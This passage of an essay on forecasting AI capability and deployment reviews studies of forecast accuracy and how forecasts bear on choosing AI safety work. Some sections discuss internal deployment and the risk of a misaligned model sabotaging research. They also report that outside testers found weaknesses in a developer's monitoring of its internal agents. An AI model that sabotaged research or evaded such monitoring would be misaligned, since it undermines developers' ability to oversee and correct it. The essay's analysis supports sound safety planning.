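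Their list mixes inventions with uses. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the four forecasts with the best grades, is about deployment. Two of the four with the worst grades are about human hibernation, which is still impossible. Another is about using nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Engineers could already do that, since the United States had blasted a large crater in Nevada in 1962, but few people were willing to accept the fallout. Albright grouped the results by field, so they do not show whether inventions or uses were easier to predict.

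*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. A forecast counted as successful if its error was within 30% of the horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years in either direction. About 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at longer horizons, even though the rule allows larger errors there. Events were as likely to happen before the predicted date as after it.

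New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the type of prediction was one of the attributes that made no significant difference to accuracy. This is at most a hint that technical and market forecasts do equally well, because the collection was so varied that a real difference could go undetected.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) deliberately left out adoption when they assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s, most of them about 2020. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted as existing if anyone in the world had qualified a system in tests, put one on sale or used one experimentally. The average accuracy was 0.76, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right.

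That is far better than the 14% in the earlier study, but the test was easier because a technology could arrive at any time before the deadline and Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. They recommend judging forecasts by technical readiness because it is easier and more objective to assess than adoption. This shows that deployment forecasts are harder to score, which doesn't necessarily make them harder to get right.

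Their most useful result is that capability forecasts about sensing, computing and communication had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found a similar gap, with about 80% of forecasts correct for computers and communication and less than half correct in other fields. So some of the errors that people attribute to the difference between capability and deployment may come from the difference between information technology and physical machinery, since a robotaxi's capability and deployment are both harder to forecast than a chatbot's.

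Kott and Perconti also describe a project that forecast when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its ten-year forecasts were off by an average of about three years in one direction and one year in the other. A three-year error would count as a success under the 30% rule, so these adoption forecasts look at least as good as forecasts of technical events. But the comparison is loose, because experts apparently judged whether a technology had reached 30% adoption, and the project's record is self-reported.

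*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), the closest thing to a direct test, analysed 69 resolved questions about AI. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could be chance. These results fit the common view that AI's test scores improve faster than its effects on the world. But the economic questions were about things like technology companies' market value, which depends on much more than the use of AI, and most questions resolved before or very soon after GPT-4's release. The biggest surprises included both benchmarks and economic indicators, so the study is better evidence about the direction of errors than about which kind of question is harder.

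Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found no strong evidence that Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants became less accurate as the horizon grew from under a year to about two years. This doesn't contradict the fall from 38% to 14%, because the longer horizons there were over ten years. Forecasters who state probabilities can also allow for a distant date by being less confident, which isn't possible when a forecast only names a single year.

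The largest study provides the least evidence on this question. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues analysed about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, and published the results in PNAS in October 2026. The main result, as summarised by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. According to the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, this was already true early on, when little information was available. But Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that forecasters overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it in elections.

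These categories group questions by subject, so a question about a benchmark and one about a product's sales could both count as technology. The overestimate seems at odds with the recent underestimates of AI. It may arise partly because many technology questions are about whether a company will launch something by a certain date, and companies often launch late.

Matching probabilities to frequencies is also a low standard. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that in a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance would match the frequencies perfectly without helping anyone predict which team would win. Similarly, if a quarter of wholesalers will adopt the invoice software, a forecaster can give each of them a 25% chance and be right on average, but these forecasts wouldn't help a salesperson decide whom to call. To compare forecasts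 of capability and deployment, researchers would also have to measure how well forecasters distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

Even a better analysis of old records might not help much with forecasts ten or more years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that most past exercises made vague predictions, stated no probabilities and had no simple forecasting method to compare the predictions with. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a forecaster was skilled or just chose easy questions.

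### Timing, amount and kind of use

Deployment dates are harder to forecast than capability dates when they depend on rare failures or a few people's decisions, as with the launch of driverless taxis or the June order against Anthropic. This is not true of deployment dates in general. When the share of firms using AI is growing smoothly, it is much easier to predict when it will pass a given level. Capability forecasts have also missed dates by decades, and no deployment forecast in the table missed by that much.

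The best evidence that amounts of use are harder to forecast than test scores is the AI Digest survey, in which revenue surprised participants more than any benchmark did, relative to how sure they had been. But this is one question with an outdated baseline, so it doesn't show that the claim is true in general.

The claim is most convincing for kinds of use, because nobody can give a probability to a use they haven't thought of. But part of this difference comes from the questions forecasters are asked. Someone who forecasts a benchmark score already knows which ability the test measures. If forecasters had to list the abilities AI will have in five years, they would probably miss some of those too. Nobody seems to have compared how well people predict new uses with how well they predict new abilities, so this version of the claim rests more on reasoning than on data.

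### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the forecaster wants to predict and how far ahead. The horizons in this table are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Method | Suits | Horizon | Known bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Test scores, task length, total revenue | Up to a year or two | Misses changes in the growth rate; repeats any error in the baseline |
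| S-shaped curve | Adoption that has passed its steepest point | A few years | Early fits often put the ceiling near the current level |
| Asking firms about their plans | Those firms' own use | About six months | Tends to miss when growth changes speed |
| Task exposure | Which work tasks people will use AI for | Gives no date | Leaves out cost, permission and use at home |
| Comparing costs with wages | How many firms would profit from adopting | As long as prices hold | Too low once suppliers share costs among customers |
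| Historical comparison | Which obstacles to expect | Decades | Favours technologies that succeeded |
| Panel of experts or superforecasters | Questions with little past data | One to five years | Recently too low on AI's capabilities and revenue |
| Prediction market | Dated yes-or-no events | Days to months | Too high on technology; unreliable with few traders |
| AI forecasting system | Large numbers of dated questions | Mostly months | Short track record |
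| Scenario | Finding questions that nobody has asked | Any | Detailed stories seem more likely than they are |

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A forecaster could therefore ask auditors whether they will ever accept invoices booked by software, and use adoption data to estimate how quickly wholesalers will buy the software if auditors do.

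AI systems can now make many of these forecasts cheaply. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. AI systems may be most useful when combined with other methods. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that the system did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions, but that averaging its forecasts with the prices did better than using the prices alone.

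Using two methods also helps to catch mistakes. Suppose the wholesalers' software suppliers booked 500,000 invoices a month in 2026 and the number doubles every year. The trend gives 2 million by 2028, while multiplying the factors gave 3.6 million. Both are within the interval of 1.6 to 8.1 million, so the forecaster might choose a number between them. If the trend had given 200,000 instead, the forecaster should look for a mistake rather than average the two, first checking whether both estimates cover the same invoices, and then which of the four factors is furthest from what wholesalers do today.

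## What this means for choosing safety work

Someone choosing AI safety work has to decide whether to rely on a forecast of deployment or of capability. When a harm grows with the number of people using AI, a deployment forecast shows roughly how much time there is to prepare. But slow adoption by everyone else gives no extra time if a model can do harm before its developer releases it.

### How much use each risk needs

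| Risk | Use it needs | Forecast that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on chatbots | Millions of regular users | Intensity of use |
| Job loss | Many employers | Adoption, and whether firms use AI to replace workers or assist them |
| Failures in hospitals, power grids and other critical services | Wide use within one sector | Use in that sector, and how many organisations share one model |
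| Serious misuse, such as a major hacking attack | A few users | When the capability becomes widely available, and how ready defenders are |
| Theft of a model | None outside the developer | Capability, and the developer's security |
| A misaligned model doing AI research | None outside the developer | Capability and internal deployment |

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend.

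Harms that depend on wide use grow roughly in proportion to the number of users. If ChatGPT had a hundredth as many users, OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people emotionally attached to it would fall to about 12,000. Critical services are different because a shared fault can affect many of them at once. If 40 hospitals use the same model to sort emergency patients, one fault can affect all 40 at the same time, whereas it would affect only one hospital if each used a different product. The adoption rate is the same in both cases, so a forecast of adoption alone would not show the difference.

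For serious misuse, the date of public release matters more than the adoption curve that follows. Suppose one user in a million would use a certain model for a serious attack. The chance that at least one such person has access is about 0.5% with 5,000 approved users and over 99.99% with 10 million users. Restricted releases like those of 2026 can therefore reduce this risk a great deal while they last. The damage also depends on defenders. Sarma and colleagues note that whether a new capability favours attackers depends on practical barriers to exploiting it, including how quickly hospitals and power companies fix their software. Forecasting the damage therefore still requires a deployment forecast, in this case of how quickly defences spread.

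The last two risks in the table do not depend on customers. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that tests just before release come too late for these risks. A thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. During internal use before release, employees could misuse the model, and a misaligned model could sabotage research. METR added that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can switch off a public service, but someone can still steal the trained model if the company's security is weak.

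### When the developer is also the user

The wholesaler needed a finished product, a contract, an auditor's approval and trained clerks before AI could book its invoices. Researchers at an AI developer can start using a new model as soon as it is trained. They need no sales contract, they understand its faults, and their complaints go directly to the people who build the next version. Some delays remain because employees still have to check the model's work and because a chip running an internal agent cannot serve a customer at the same time.

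Developers also use AI far more intensively than most customers could afford to. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, a researcher would spend $5.75 million over a year of 250 working days.

Heavy use does not show that AI can do the research alone. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 50% of Google's new code by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, and human developers reviewed it. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because if an engineer tells an agent what to change and then corrects five lines out of a hundred, AI has written 95% of the code in a change that still needed a human.

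Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI doing that work by itself. Both statements could be true, but a careless reader would draw opposite forecasts from them.

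OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. Udinmwen reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents the harder task of inventing a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was an early version of the test and used only one technique for comparison, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on other research problems.

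The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

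That 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and METR got a lower figure of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It also found that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Still, a doubling is more than some specialists had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. An outsider who extended the trend in public models could have missed it.

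Outsiders now have some access to this information. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing employees and examining internal data. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company on agreed subjects. These arrangements have limits. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, although METR could at least reveal that the redactions mattered.

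### Resilience or prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most safety effort into deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The many steps between a capability and its effects give people chances to intervene. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can foresee most social effects, they favour resilience, which means building institutions that can notice harm, limit it and recover quickly. For example, their original essay on AI as normal technology recommends fighting AI-written phishing emails with better email filters, because a request for a polite message from a bank does not show who will send it. A filter would work whichever model wrote the email, even one without safeguards.

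The obvious difficulty is internal deployment, which lacks several of the steps they rely on. They reply that AI systems with the wrong goals can still be controlled, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Recent experience gives some reason for doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as it stood in July 2026, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems. This shows that outside testing can improve control, but also that a leading developer had not achieved reliable control by default.

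Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends partly on what people choose to do. *Lab vs. Life* reduces it to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI. Anthropic's employees are still making the choice Narayanan and Kapoor hope for, but supervision is getting harder, and employees have begun using AI to keep track of their agents.

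As an alternative, METR recommended in 2025 that developers act earlier by forecasting a model's capabilities before training it, testing for dangerous ones before employees use it widely, protecting it from theft, and disclosing more about unreleased models. The main problem is that people who act early may be wrong about the danger. Sarma and colleagues, in a report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Rules that are too strict can also protect large companies from smaller rivals and delay tools that defenders need. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. The risk of being wrong about the danger is a stronger objection to restricting research than to improving security, since protecting a model from theft does little harm if the model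 turns out to be safe.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling every developer gets harder as more of them become able to build a dangerous system. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, and divides the methods into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For example, a government could prepare for AI-assisted attacks on a power grid by deterring attackers, fixing vulnerable software and keeping spare equipment for restoring power.

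But defences have to spread too. A power company that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take ten years to replace the control software that attackers can now break into. Slow diffusion, which seems to allow time for adaptation, can therefore also delay it. Repair also does little good after some harms, such as the release of a deadly pathogen.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, drew attention to how much time adaptation has. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued that governments cannot stop capabilities from spreading for long, but can use the "adaptation buffer" between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. A rough calculation shows what determines its length. Suppose the first developer spends C on training, another developer with a budget of B is willing to publish its model for anyone to download,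 and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of k each year. The second developer can afford to catch up after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years.

If C is $1 billion, B is $250 million and k is 3, the buffer lasts about 15 months. If k is 10, it lasts about seven months. These numbers are invented, but they show that the buffer depends on how fast costs fall and on the richest developer willing to publish. The average company's adoption rate isn't in the formula.

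The buffer can also end without warning if someone steals the first model. And the public cannot start preparing if the capability first appears in a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Toner's proposal therefore needs the security and disclosure that METR recommends. The nine weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5 were enough to fix many software flaws, but not to replace a hospital's computer system.

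### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Emotional dependence on chatbots fits this pattern. When OpenAI published its estimate, removing the features users were attached to would already have upset a great many people.

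Forecasting can help a little by providing some information early. Collingridge doubted that it could provide enough, and recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A hospital can follow this advice by keeping staff trained to work without its AI system and buying software that lets it change suppliers. These precautions are most useful when nobody can foresee which harm will occur, as with many unexpected uses of chatbots.

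Slow diffusion makes the dilemma easier, because early users can discover problems before everyone depends on the technology. This is the best argument for resilience. But internal deployment makes the dilemma worse, because a developer can come to depend on its own agents within months while the evidence of what they do stays inside the company.

### Rules triggered by capability or by use

Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the trigger for a policy to the harm it addresses. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages, but governments have to prepare them in advance, since setting up retraining programmes and expanding unemployment insurance can take years. If job losses spread faster than that, workers will go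 without help until the programmes are ready.

A capability trigger can come early enough, but people may disagree about whether a model has reached it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in November, judging in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research had been crossed. A company that judges whether its own models have crossed a threshold has a commercial reason to decide that they haven't.

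The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has triggers based on both capability and deployment. Developers of general-purpose models have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The law uses this amount of computing as a stand-in for capability. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers who neglect them began a year later. The Commission can also extend the duties to models below the limit, considering, among other things, whether at least 10,000 business users in the EU have access.

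Other parts of the Act depend on what people use AI for. They set requirements for systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run power supplies, among other uses. Most of these requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

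A computing limit is easy to check, but it becomes less accurate as software improves. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one at the limit would need just over 10²⁴ operations two years later, well below the limit. Use triggers avoid this problem because screening job applicants is the same use whichever model does it. But they don't prevent theft, and they may come too late for serious misuse. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally, because most of its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market.

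### Choosing between three projects

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of three projects. The first helps hospitals and power companies practise working without AI, and would be ready within a year. The second trains inspectors to check AI in critical services, but its first graduates are five years away. The third builds tools that detect when a developer's internal agents break its rules. The foundation scores each project by how much harm it would prevent if AI spreads through critical services in three years (fast) and if it takes fifteen (slow).

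| Project | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Backup drills | 90 | 20 |
| Inspectors | 30 | 70 |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 60 | 60 |

Monitoring, in the third row, scores the same in both columns because developers will use their own agents even if hospitals adopt agents slowly. If p is the chance of fast diffusion, the expected scores are 20 + 70p for the drills, 70 − 40p for the inspectors and 60 for monitoring. The drills are best if p is above 57%, the inspectors if it is below 25%, and monitoring in between.

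A foundation that thinks fast and slow diffusion are equally likely should choose monitoring, for a score of 60. If it could learn for certain which would happen, it would choose drills for fast diffusion and inspectors for slow diffusion, and would expect (90 + 70)/2, or 80. No forecast can therefore be worth more than 20 points to it. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time, whether diffusion turns out to be fast or slow. The foundation would choose drills after a forecast of fast diffusion and expect 76, and it would choose inspectors after a forecast of slow diffusion and expect 62. The average is 69, so the forecaster would be worth 9 points. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because neither forecast would move p far enough to change the foundation's choice.

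Now suppose the foundation learns that developers' agents are doing much more unsupervised research than it thought, so it raises the score for monitoring to 95 in both columns. Monitoring is then best whether diffusion is fast or slow, so this information about capability and internal deployment settles the decision, and even a perfect forecast of diffusion would not change it.

The scores are guesses, and they can matter as much as the forecast. If monitoring would prevent 52 points of harm instead of 60, it would be the best choice only when p is between 45% and 46%. A real foundation could also divide its money among the projects, which makes sense if the first million dollars spent on each does more good than the second. But the method still helps the foundation decide whether to pay for a better forecast. It should do so only if different plausible values of p would lead to different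 choices.

### What to measure

For critical services, the share of organisations that use AI is less useful to know than the share that let it act without a person's approval, and how long organisations could keep working if it failed. Regulators could ask hospitals and power companies for this information every year, much as Britain's radiology departments already report what they use AI for. Regulators could also ask which model each organisation depends on, to find out whether a fault in one model could stop many services at once.

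Incident reports show what goes wrong, but analysts have to compare the number of incidents with the amount of use. If hospitals report 40 incidents in 2 million hours of use one year and 60 in 6 million the next, the total has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million hours. The rate could have fallen because the software improved or because staff stopped reporting minor faults. Inspectors could find out which by examining a random sample of cases themselves. For rare catastrophes, studying near misses is more informative than waiting for the harm to happen.

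Internal use is the hardest to see from outside and can change fastest, so Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments could be too slow. Developers could start by reporting the measures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which cover how much employees use agents, how that compares with the cost of their own labour, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how the company's capability index changes. Developers could also report what share of their computing goes to safety research. METR planned to check this at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the investigation midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

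The figures would be more useful if companies agreed on definitions. Google DeepMind's 88% is a share of code changes, OpenAI's 46% is a share of research tasks, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is a rate of progress. Nobody can tell from these numbers which company depends most on its own AI.
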